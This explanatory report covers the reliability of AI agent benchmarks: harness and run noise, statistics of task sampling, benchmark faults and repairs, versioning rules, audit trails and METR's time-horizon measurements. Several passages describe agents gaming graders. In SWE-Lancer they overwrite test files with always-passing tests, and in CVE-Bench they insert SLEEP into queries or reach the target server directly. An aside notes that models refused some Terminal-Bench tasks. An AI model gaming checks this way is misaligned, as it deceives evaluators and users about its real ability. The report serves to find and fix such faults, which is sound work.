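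Some gaps come from how a harness is set up rather than how good it is. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in one harness that Bjarnason and colleagues used and 34.9% in the other, but the first allowed 500 tool calls per task and the second only 100. Liu and Han cite a study in which a harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A low score may therefore mean that the testers connected the harness poorly.

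Most such studies ran each combination only once or twice, so it is unclear how much of a gap is due to chance. Liu and Han therefore compared switching harnesses with rerunning the same one. They used Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the original harness. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no harness was clearly better than another.

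Some pairs of model and harness did show real effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, likely because of a limit on the length of a single reply. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply is cut short, but OpenCode doesn't, and 34 of its attempts ended with a cut-off reply. Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 of 45 in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20.

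Liu and Han also show how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

These results don't contradict the 29.9-point drop. Buchanan and colleagues used a different benchmark and time limits that cut off many attempts. Liu and Han tested mostly on SWE-bench, and the harnesses they chose are all in everyday use. Scores can differ between harnesses by anywhere from 0 to 30 points, so a result for one model under one set of limits is weak evidence about other models or limits.

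### The choice of tasks

No number of repeat runs on the same tasks can remove all the uncertainty about how the agent would do on similar work. If the builders had collected a different 500 tasks in the same way, those might have been a little easier or harder. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on the tasks in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", the success rate on the wider range of tasks like them. Estimates of generalized accuracy are always less certain.

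In the invented case, the agent's chance of success is 100% on 300 tasks, 50% on 100 and zero on 100. The variance of these chances, which is the average squared distance from their 70% mean, is 0.16. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.8 points from the choice of tasks. The random choices within one run have a standard error of 1 point. The squares of the two errors add, so the total is √(1.8² + 1²), or about 2 points.

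The 95% confidence interval for a single run is therefore about 4 points either way. Unlimited repeats of the same tasks would narrow it only to about 3.5 points either way. For estimating general ability, 500 attempts are better used on 500 different tasks. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about the same but double the standard error, from about 2 points to 4.1.

This calculation treats the 500 tasks as a random sample of similar work. But the SWE-bench tasks come from only 12 projects, and tasks from the same project tend to resemble each other, so the uncertainty about an agent's score on other projects is probably larger than calculated.

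Small samples can mislead even when they are random. SWE-bench's developers blogged about an agent that switched randomly between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 between steps. It solved 39 of 50 randomly chosen tasks, or 78%. A similar agent, which alternated between the two models, solved 66.6% of all 500 tasks. The developers noted that the 50 tasks seemed slightly easier than the rest.

Comparing two agents is easier than measuring one, provided they attempt the same tasks. If the tasks are unusually easy, both agents benefit, and the difference between their scores changes much less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends comparing models task by task for this reason. When Wang did this for many pairs of models, the random choices within runs usually contributed more uncertainty than the choice of tasks. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point,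 the choice of SWE-bench Verified tasks contributed only about a sixth as much uncertainty as the random choices within runs.

Suppose a new version of the invented agent solves the 100 uncertain tasks 60% of the time instead of 50%. On average, it solves 10 more tasks, which adds 2 points to its score. If each version runs once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.4 points from chance, and the old version will do at least as well about 9% of the time. The choice of tasks adds less than 0.2 points. Repeated runs are therefore a good use of money when comparing two similar agents.

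Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

2 × (2.8 × standard deviation of one run / difference)²

runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in their experiment, that means 2 runs to detect a 5-point difference, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. For the invented agents it would take 4 runs each to detect the 2-point improvement. The formula applies to differences on the same fixed set of tasks.

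### What to fix, repeat and report

Some of this variation is avoidable. Testers who compare models can use one harness with the same limits for all of them. To compare harnesses, testers have to keep the model and its limits the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026) lists what stayed the same when only the harness changed, including the tasks, the exact model, the software that runs it, the amount of text it can take in and the time limit.

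Leaderboards can enforce some of these conditions. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), entries to the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard must attempt each task five times and may not change the limits on time, processors, memory or storage. Terminal-Bench's published command for running version 4.1 specifies the benchmark version, the service that hosts the containers, the harness, the model and the number of attempts. It doesn't specify the harness version, so testers have to record that separately. The harness version matters because popular harnesses have more than two new releases a day, as Liu and Han note.

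| What to record | Details that can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, temperature and reasoning effort |
| Harness | Version, instructions, tools and handling of long or cut-off replies |
| Benchmark | Version, omitted tasks and any model used as a judge |
| Computing resources | Processors, guaranteed memory and the limit at which the container stops |
| Time and length | Time limit, maximum number of steps, and token limits per reply and per task |
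| Runs | Number, dates, score of each run and treatment of infrastructure errors |

How testers count infrastructure errors can matter as much as any other setting. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20, and loses the other 20 to crashes. Its score is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 75% if the tester leaves them out. Leaving them out is fair if the tester's equipment caused them, but less fair if the agent caused them by using too much memory. Infrastructure errors can affect a large share of attempts. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of attempts because of them when analysing why agents failed.

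Testers should also spread the runs over several days and times, as Anthropic recommends, because the same slow connection may affect all five runs in one evening. Publishing every run's result on each task is better than publishing only an average, because others can then calculate pass@k, pass^k and the standard deviation, and compare agents task by task.

Even a complete record doesn't let others repeat a test exactly if the model runs on its developer's computers. Outsiders can't control how busy the servers are or see which software the servers run. The developer may also update or withdraw the model. DeepSeek, for example, replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han ran both models in OpenCode on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. The older model solved 19 and the newer one solved 27, so testing the replacement can't confirm the original result.

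A model with published weights avoids this problem, because testers can keep a copy and run it on the same software and hardware each time. With a hosted model, they can usually check only that a new average falls within the expected scatter of the old one, and only while the same version is available. Once that version is gone, others can regrade the old attempts from saved transcripts and final files, but nobody can run new ones.

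## How should a benchmark be checked, repaired and reported?

Many faults in agent benchmarks became known only after companies had published scores. Builders can catch some of them before release with a few easy checks. Others appear later, when websites change or agents find unexpected solutions, so a benchmark needs upkeep for as long as people use it.

### Checks before release

The two cheapest checks don't need a language model. The builder first runs the reference solution, which should pass. If it fails, the task may be impossible. The builder then runs an agent that does nothing, to confirm that it fails, because a grader that passes it is checking nothing useful. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write tasks in the Terminal-Bench format, requires both checks.

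A faulty task can still pass both checks, as the pylint task with the unstated function name does. Terminal-Bench therefore also runs a strong agent, which may find a valid solution that the grader rejects, and a cheating agent, which tries to pass without doing the task. Subject experts then compare the instruction with the tests.

Builders should also grade the same finished work several times, because some tests pass or fail at random. A few repeats aren't enough to find a rare fault. If a test wrongly rejects a correct solution one time in ten, it has a 59% chance of accepting that solution five times in a row. The builder would need 29 gradings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong rejection. For graders that rely on a language model, Zhu and colleagues recommend measuring how often the model's repeated grades match each other and how often they match people's grades.

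Trial runs with ordinary agents can reveal faults too. Zhu and colleagues advise looking for results that don't fit the difficulty of the task. If every agent fails a supposedly easy task, the task may be impossible. If agents succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

Finally, people who haven't seen the solution can attempt the task, which shows whether the instruction is clear enough. College students solved 72% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, so Epoch AI inferred that unclear instructions affect at most 28%. The true share could be higher, because a person can guess the intended meaning of an unclear instruction and pass. Some of the students' failures may have had other causes, such as a lack of motivation.

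### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues, called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, collects these checks and many others. They drew it up from 17 well-known benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience as builders. It has three parts:

- **Task validity** covers the tools, the environment and the set-up of each task. For example, builders should remove everything left over from the previous task and keep the answers where the agent can't reach them.
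- **Outcome validity** covers the grader, with separate items for each kind of result. A grader that looks for a phrase in the agent's answer has to cope with the word "not", and one that compares the final state of a database has to allow for every correct final state.
- **Reporting** covers what the builders publish, including known weaknesses, their likely effect on scores, statistical uncertainty and baselines for comparison.

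Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. For eight of the ten, the reporting did not mention weaknesses in the benchmark's design or implementation.

These counts weight every item on the list equally, so they don't show how much each fault matters. The researchers therefore ran experiments to measure the effects of some of the faults.

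| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An idle agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | The test data vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Graders accept some empty answers and ignore irrelevant additions | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
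| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The idle agent scored 38% on τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. One run of the idle agent would have exposed the problem. Fixing it is harder, because leaving the database unchanged is the right response to these requests. To tell a justified refusal from doing nothing, the grader would also have to check, for example, whether the agent looked up the booking and explained the rule.

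SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, shows that a password may not protect a grader. It kept its tests in a password-protected archive. Without the password, the agent could not read the tests, but it could list their file names and replace them with tests that always pass.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, the security benchmark. One kind of attack makes a database pause when a guess about its contents is right, so the attacker can learn the contents from the delays. The grader checked for this attack by looking for the command SLEEP in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log without having run, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query. This flaw inflated results by 32.5 percentage points.

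In another attack, the agent has to make the application contact a forbidden server. In mock runs, agents passed this test suspiciously often. The researchers found that an agent could contact the server directly, because both were on the same internal network. Success rates fell by 10% after they blocked this. They estimated that the checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench by 33 points overall, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result.

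### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Checks before release don't find everything, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had similar problems. Each of its 89 tasks came with a human-written solution, according to *Terminal-Bench* (2026). People and language models had reviewed the tasks, and testers had tried to cheat on them, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

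Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to help work through these reports. One agent gathered the task's files, transcripts of earlier runs and users' complaints. Another decided what kind of fault the task had, if any, and drafted a repair. A third looked for flaws in that verdict and ran the reference solution. The agents could only propose changes, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which to accept.

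Terminal-Bench 2.1, released in May 2026, includes repairs to 28 tasks, some of which had more than one fault. In 16 tasks, the instruction didn't match the tests. Twelve had "drifted", meaning that something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the tasks were first released. Eight had an unsuitable environment, usually with too little memory or time.

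When an instruction and its tests disagree, a maintainer can change either one. The Chinese AI company Z.ai had already published a corrected version of the benchmark, and it usually added the missing requirement to the instruction. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because adding to the instruction can give away part of the answer. Z.ai had also added a note to five tasks telling agents that they could not view images. Buchanan and colleagues left out this note, which would have held back agents that can view them.

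For tasks with too few resources, the team required enough for the reference solution and the grader to run reliably, and at least one and a half times what they were seen to need. The team did not tune the limits to any particular agent because that would have required many more runs and more decisions open to dispute.

The AI agents' judgement was useful but unreliable. Their precision and recall imply that they flagged about 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because their own findings had helped to produce the list. Buchanan and colleagues then tried the method on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks, and people reviewed every task. The reviewers confirmed 12 of the agents' 14 flags, but also found faults that the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with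 two plausible answers.

### What the repairs did to scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Five tasks produced most of the change. In one of them, polyglot-c-py, the team changed only the tests, and the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions.

Repairs also lowered some pass rates. In a task called overfull-hbox, a broken environment had left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad work. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. The rate rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one, though many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The average pass rate across all 89 tasks rose by about 4 percentage points.

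After the repairs, agents' scores changed by very different amounts. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, the largest gain reported in the Terminal-Bench (2026) release note, and rose three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents' scores fell slightly. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little to help agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

The ranking as a whole hardly changed. The Spearman correlation between the rankings on the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. That is about what would result if 12 of the 19 agents had each moved two places. A correlation this high is easier to reach when the agents range from weak to very strong, as these did. A buyer choosing between two agents ranked next to each other near the top could still have picked a different one after the repairs.

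### Version 4.0 and the version rule

Terminal-Bench 3.0 followed in July 2026 with 74 new, harder tasks. For version 4.0, released in August, the Terminal-Bench team reset the time, memory and processors allotted to every task, using the method from Anthropic's resource experiment. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, which left 66. It removed two because models refused to do them, two because their solutions were public, two because of problems it could not resolve, and two because they were saturated. The team counts a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five.

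Although this release added no tasks, the team called it 4.0 rather than 3.1 because users can now tell from the version number what to do with their old results. Each number has three parts, as in 4.0.0.

| Part that increases | What changed | What to do with old runs |
|---|---|---|
| First | The tasks, instructions, data, tools or the agent's resources | Rerun the agents |
| Second | The grader | Regrade the saved work |
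| Third | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution or a dependency that the team has now fixed at one version | Reuse the results |

The later step from 4.0 to 4.1 changed the second part, so under this rule old runs need only a new grade.

The rule saves money because running agents is expensive. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, a full run of one agent costs from about $100 to $9,600, and the 22 entries with a listed cost add up to roughly $80,000. Each task also has its own version, so changing a few tasks doesn't require rerunning the whole benchmark. If the team had followed this practice for version 2.1, testers could have kept their results for the 61 unchanged tasks.

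Regrading an agent's work requires planning before the original run. Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced a separate container for the grader. When the agent finishes, the harness copies out its work, such as source code or a database snapshot, and passes it to that container. Later, a tester can give the same files to a new grader. Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark, saves the new verdict as a separate result without changing the original. But according to Harbor's documentation, every file the new grader needs must have been saved during the original run. If the old grader needed only a finished program and the new one also needs its source code, the tester may have to run the agent again.

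Fixing a package at one version, as in the third row of the table, leaves old results valid if the agents ran with that version. If the package had already changed between two agents' runs, those agents took slightly different tests, and reusing both results preserves the difference.

### Repairs and comparison over time

Correcting a benchmark changes what its score means. Epoch AI raised this concern about OSWorld, whose builders changed most of its instructions in July 2025 and about another 10% afterwards. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, newer models will seem to have improved more than they have. Many people also kept calling every version "OSWorld", so readers may not know which version a score came from. Epoch AI respects the effort to fix errors but considers continual changes highly unusual for this kind of benchmark.

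Repairing a benchmark can change scores substantially. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points between versions 2.0 and 2.1, when only the benchmark had changed. Anyone who compared an older model's score on version 2.0 with a newer model's score on version 2.1 could have mistaken several points gained from the repairs for progress in the models.

The Terminal-Bench team takes the opposite view in *Continuous Benchmarks*, arguing that a benchmark can become more valuable with age if its builders release tasks early, publish corrections often and encourage users to report bugs.

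The drifted tasks partly support this argument, because an unedited benchmark stays constant only if nothing in it depends on the outside world. Terminal-Bench 2.0 fixed the contents of its containers, but agents still had internet access, and 12 tasks changed. A model tested after a package had changed would have faced a harder test than one tested before, even though nobody had edited the benchmark.

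Keeping old versions unchanged meets much of Epoch AI's objection. For each release of *OSWorld 2.0*, the builders publish a list identifying the exact tasks, website code, program code and virtual-machine images. They make corrections in a new release, leave the old one unchanged, and advise comparing scores only within one release. Terminal-Bench also keeps old versions available. Version 2.1 could still be run after 4.0 came out, and Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page had a leaderboard of 22 entries, last updated in September 2026.

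Freezing a benchmark keeps its known faults, though, and cannot stop live websites from changing. It also doesn't let us compare an old agent tested only on the old version with a new agent tested only on the new one. *DeepFact* (2026), which describes an evolving benchmark for checking facts in research reports, suggests regrading the old agent's saved work with the new version. That works when the answers or the grader have changed, but not when the task itself has, because the saved work was done for a different task.

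For those cases, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running some of the same agents on both versions, if possible on matching tasks. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both version 2.0 and version 2.1. On average, an agent's new score was 2.1 points plus 1.04 times its old one, so an agent that scored 50% on version 2.0 would be expected to score about 54% on version 2.1.

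The prediction can be far off for a single agent, as with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which scored more than 7 points above it. The formula also applies only to this pair of versions, so someone has to produce a new one after each major change, while the older models can still be run.

The change from version 3.0 to 4.0 had an even clearer effect near the top of the leaderboard. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8%. On version 4.0, Fable 5 led by 44.5% to 37.3%, a gap larger than the leaderboard's 3.8-point margin for each score. The longer time limit may have helped Fable 5, which used about twice as many tokens in the earlier test, but the removed and repaired tasks or different model settings could also explain the reversal.

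A public record of changes helps readers investigate such cases. Each Terminal-Bench task has a list of changes, and the team publishes the user reports it received, whether it agreed with them and how it reviewed each repair. A reader who has the results for every task can compare two versions using only the tasks that stayed the same. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 have 61 such tasks, but these are easier on the whole than the tasks that changed. Versions 3.0 and 4.0 have none, because the team changed the resources of every task.

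Continual repair therefore suits people comparing today's agents, who only need to agree on a version. Anyone following progress over several years needs either a frozen version or a chain of overlapping runs, in which each link adds some uncertainty.

### An audit trail with every score

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Most people who see a score will never look at the benchmark's list of changes. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The director doesn't learn that the model may have seen some of the answers in training, or that some tests check for things not mentioned in the task.

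The audit trail is a short record that accompanies the score wherever it appears. Ganhotra wants it to state how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the testers did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are known to be cleaner than the rest, the record should also give a separate score for them.

Suppose the director's model passed 350 of 500 tasks, or 70%. Reviewers had judged 80 of the tasks faulty, and the model passed 50 of those. On the 420 sound tasks it passed 300, or 71.4%, so the faults made little difference to the score. But the transcripts showed that the agent had copied a published fix in 30 of those 300 passes. Counting those 30 as failures lowers the score on the sound tasks to 270 of 420, or 64.3%, which readers could not tell from the 70% alone.

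A company can also inflate a second, "clean" score by looking for faults only in the tasks its own model failed, which removes failures but keeps undeserved passes. Reviewers should therefore choose the clean tasks without knowing which ones the model passed, or examine passes and failures equally closely.

Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and later for SWE-Bench Pro, it published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so other testers could not simply drop the faulty tasks and recalculate their scores.

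One reason to withhold some of this information is that a public list of unstated requirements would reveal to future models that the pylint task needs a function called get_annotation. Those models could then pass a test that is unfair to models that haven't seen the list. Builders can avoid this by repairing or removing the task before they publish the details. If they want to keep the task unrepaired, they could publish only its number and the kind of fault, which is enough for others to exclude it.

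### Developers' internal benchmarks

Ganhotra wants the same standard for benchmarks that companies keep private. Besides OpenAI's Expert-SWE, the examples include CursorBench, on which Cursor reported its own model's results, and an internal coding test on which Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with an earlier Anthropic model.

A company could disclose a good deal without releasing the tasks.

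| What to report | For a public benchmark | For an internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | A link to the exact version | Number of tasks, their sources, languages and typical length |
| Review | Who checked the tasks, and the verdict on each | Who checked them, how many were faulty and a few sample tasks |
| Unstated requirements | The tasks affected, or the repairs made | The share of tasks affected |
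| Leaks | Checks of training data and transcripts | The same checks, and which of the company's teams could see the tasks |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs, margin of error and a score on the clean tasks | The same, with results for other companies' models |
| Changes | A public list for each version | The date and reason for each change, and a fingerprint of the files |

The fingerprint in the last row is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a set of files. Changing even one character of the files almost certainly produces a different code, and nobody can work out the tasks from the code. If a company published the hash before it trained a model, an outside reviewer who later saw the tasks in confidence could confirm that the company had not changed them, for example by dropping the tasks its model failed.

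A hash doesn't prove that the tasks are good or that the company didn't train on them. To judge that, the reviewer would also need to see the graders, a sample of transcripts and some record of what went into training. Results for competitors' models would help too, because a company that trained on its own test would probably have a much larger lead on it than on independent tests of similar work. However, such a lead could also mean that the company built the test around what its model does best.

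## What do several levels of difficulty show that one score does not?

A benchmark without leaks or faults can still reveal little about an agent if its tasks are all too hard or all too easy. When every model fails, there is a floor effect, and a model that came close gets the same zero as one that made no progress. The opposite problem, a ceiling effect, occurs as a benchmark becomes saturated and models score near the maximum. A range of difficulty delays both problems because an agent can solve some of the tasks but not others.

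Several levels also show where an agent succeeds. OpenAI had developers estimate how long each SWE-bench Verified task would take. They put 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes and 45 at over an hour. An agent that solved every task up to an hour and none of the longer ones would score 91%, the same as an agent that missed 9% of the tasks at every length. However, each level contains fewer tasks than the full benchmark, so its score is less precise. A 50% success rate on the 45 longest tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

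The security company Irregular sorts its FrontierCyber challenges into four levels. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates of two OpenAI models.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

An average would show that the newer model is better, but not that it gained most on the easy challenges or that scores on the hardest level are still at or near zero. The table also casts doubt on the difficulty labels, since GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on easy challenges than on hard ones.

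Levels can also help explain a change in a score. GPT-4o's best result rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which has a larger share of short tasks. OpenAI found that success also rose within levels, most clearly in the two easiest, so the change in the mix of tasks does not explain the whole increase. Removing impossible tasks should produce such a rise within levels.

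### Deciding which tasks are hard

Expert estimates like OpenAI's are quick to collect. The developers who made OpenAI's estimates assumed that the task was sound and that the engineer could work out the solution, so the figures leave out the chance of failure. Such estimates can also be far off. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared its own estimates with measured times and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A task estimated at one hour could easily take 20 minutes or three hours.

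METR prefers to pay skilled people to do the tasks and time them. This is more accurate but expensive, since timing four people on one 40-hour task means paying for 160 hours of professional work.

Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, measures each challenge's difficulty by the fastest team's time in the original competition. These times were already available, and the contestants were trying hard. But the fastest of many teams doesn't represent a typical professional, and its members may have divided up the work or tackled other challenges first.

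Another measure of difficulty is the number of steps a task takes. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that its tasks take leading agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. But the count depends heavily on the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps per task when it could send several actions at once and about 190 when it had to send them one at a time. Some jobs, such as renaming 200 files by hand, also take many steps without being hard.

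Testers can rate difficulty without human measurements by calling a task hard if few models solve it. Item-response theory, which examiners use for school tests, does this systematically. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate every task's difficulty and every model's ability together. This method is circular when used alone, because the only evidence that a task is hard is that models fail it. A broken task that no model can pass will therefore be rated as the hardest.

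Labeling tasks "hard" because an agent failed them in one run can also make chance look like progress. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and fails 50 of them. If the tester labels those 50 "hard" and runs the same agent again, it will solve about 25 of them, which looks like improvement on hard tasks. An outside measure of difficulty, such as how long people take to do each task, helps prevent this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recommend estimating difficulty from the models' results and then checking how well human time predicts it.

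### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) uses the time people take on tasks to measure models' ability. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. It does not measure how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

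The people METR times generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply that chance falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve. Its software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

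Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 77%.

| Human time | Doublings from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | −1 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | +1 | 35% |
| 4 hours | +2 | 23% |

The same curve gives the horizon for other success rates. At 80%, this model's horizon is only about 12 minutes, which is a more useful figure for someone who needs reliable work.

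Broken tasks can distort the measured horizon even though the model's ability stays the same. If 30% of the 4-hour tasks reject every solution, success on them falls from 23% to 16%. Estimating the horizon from those tasks alone, with the slope kept at 0.6, gives about 36 minutes. Drawing a curve through both the 15-minute and the 4-hour results gives a steeper slope and a horizon of about 48 minutes. Such faults are likely among the hardest tasks, as in SWE-bench Verified. *OSWorld 2.0* also warns that long tasks are hard to check because small errors add up over many steps.

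A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may solve some tasks of that length every time and others never. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that it always solved about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates the curve predicts, this would happen only about 60% of the time. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than one would expect from the horizon.

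### How uncertain the horizon is

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

This shortage became serious when models began to solve most of the long tasks. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. The tasks therefore create a ceiling effect, even though a horizon has no maximum value.

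When a model nears the limit of what a benchmark can measure, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

Suppose, for example, that a model solves 95% of 15-minute tasks and 70% of 4-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 12 hours. If success on the short tasks rises to 99%, the curve has to fall more steeply to pass through the same 70%, and it reaches 50% at about 7.5 hours. The few extra failures on short tasks had flattened the curve and raised the 50% estimate.

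Recent 50% horizons fall by up to 35% under some other curves that fit the data reasonably well. The choice of tasks can matter even more. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most models' horizons changed little, but Opus 4.6's dropped to about 7 hours. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

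Human completion times are also uncertain, and METR thinks most of its longest tasks probably take humans less time than listed. The highest values in noisy data tend to be too high, so the strongest models' time horizons may be overestimated.

Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with several treatments of human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time (how long it takes for the horizon to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor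 of 2.3. An error that grew with task length could still change the trend, for example if METR had given the hardest tasks to its fastest people.

Changing the tasks altered the trend. When METR moved from its first set to version 1.1, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5.

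METR's latest version, which appeared on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

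The November version also includes open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A horizon of a week on tasks that a program can grade is therefore weak evidence of how well models would do a week of work that depends on judgement.

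### Where human time stops matching difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well across version 1.1 as a whole. But among tasks that take about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The two increases look the same size on METR's chart because both are tenfold. Among longer tasks, difficulty could also rise slowly with length over some ranges and quickly over others.

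In some other fields, the time people need for a task is a poorer guide to whether agents will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found only a weak link between human time and success on tasks about understanding video. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that tasks people consider easy often remain hard for agents.

Another problem is that some long tasks are really many short ones. A hundred-question arithmetic test, for example, may take a child most of an hour, but each question is short. METR tries to exclude such tasks. Cotra, who works there, suspects that many projects lasting months are similar, because people can divide them into parts that take a few weeks at most. If so, an agent that can do 80-hour tasks might be able to do much larger projects, provided other agents can divide the work and keep track of it. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since people benefit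 from understanding the whole project. One of Cotra's colleagues suggests measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

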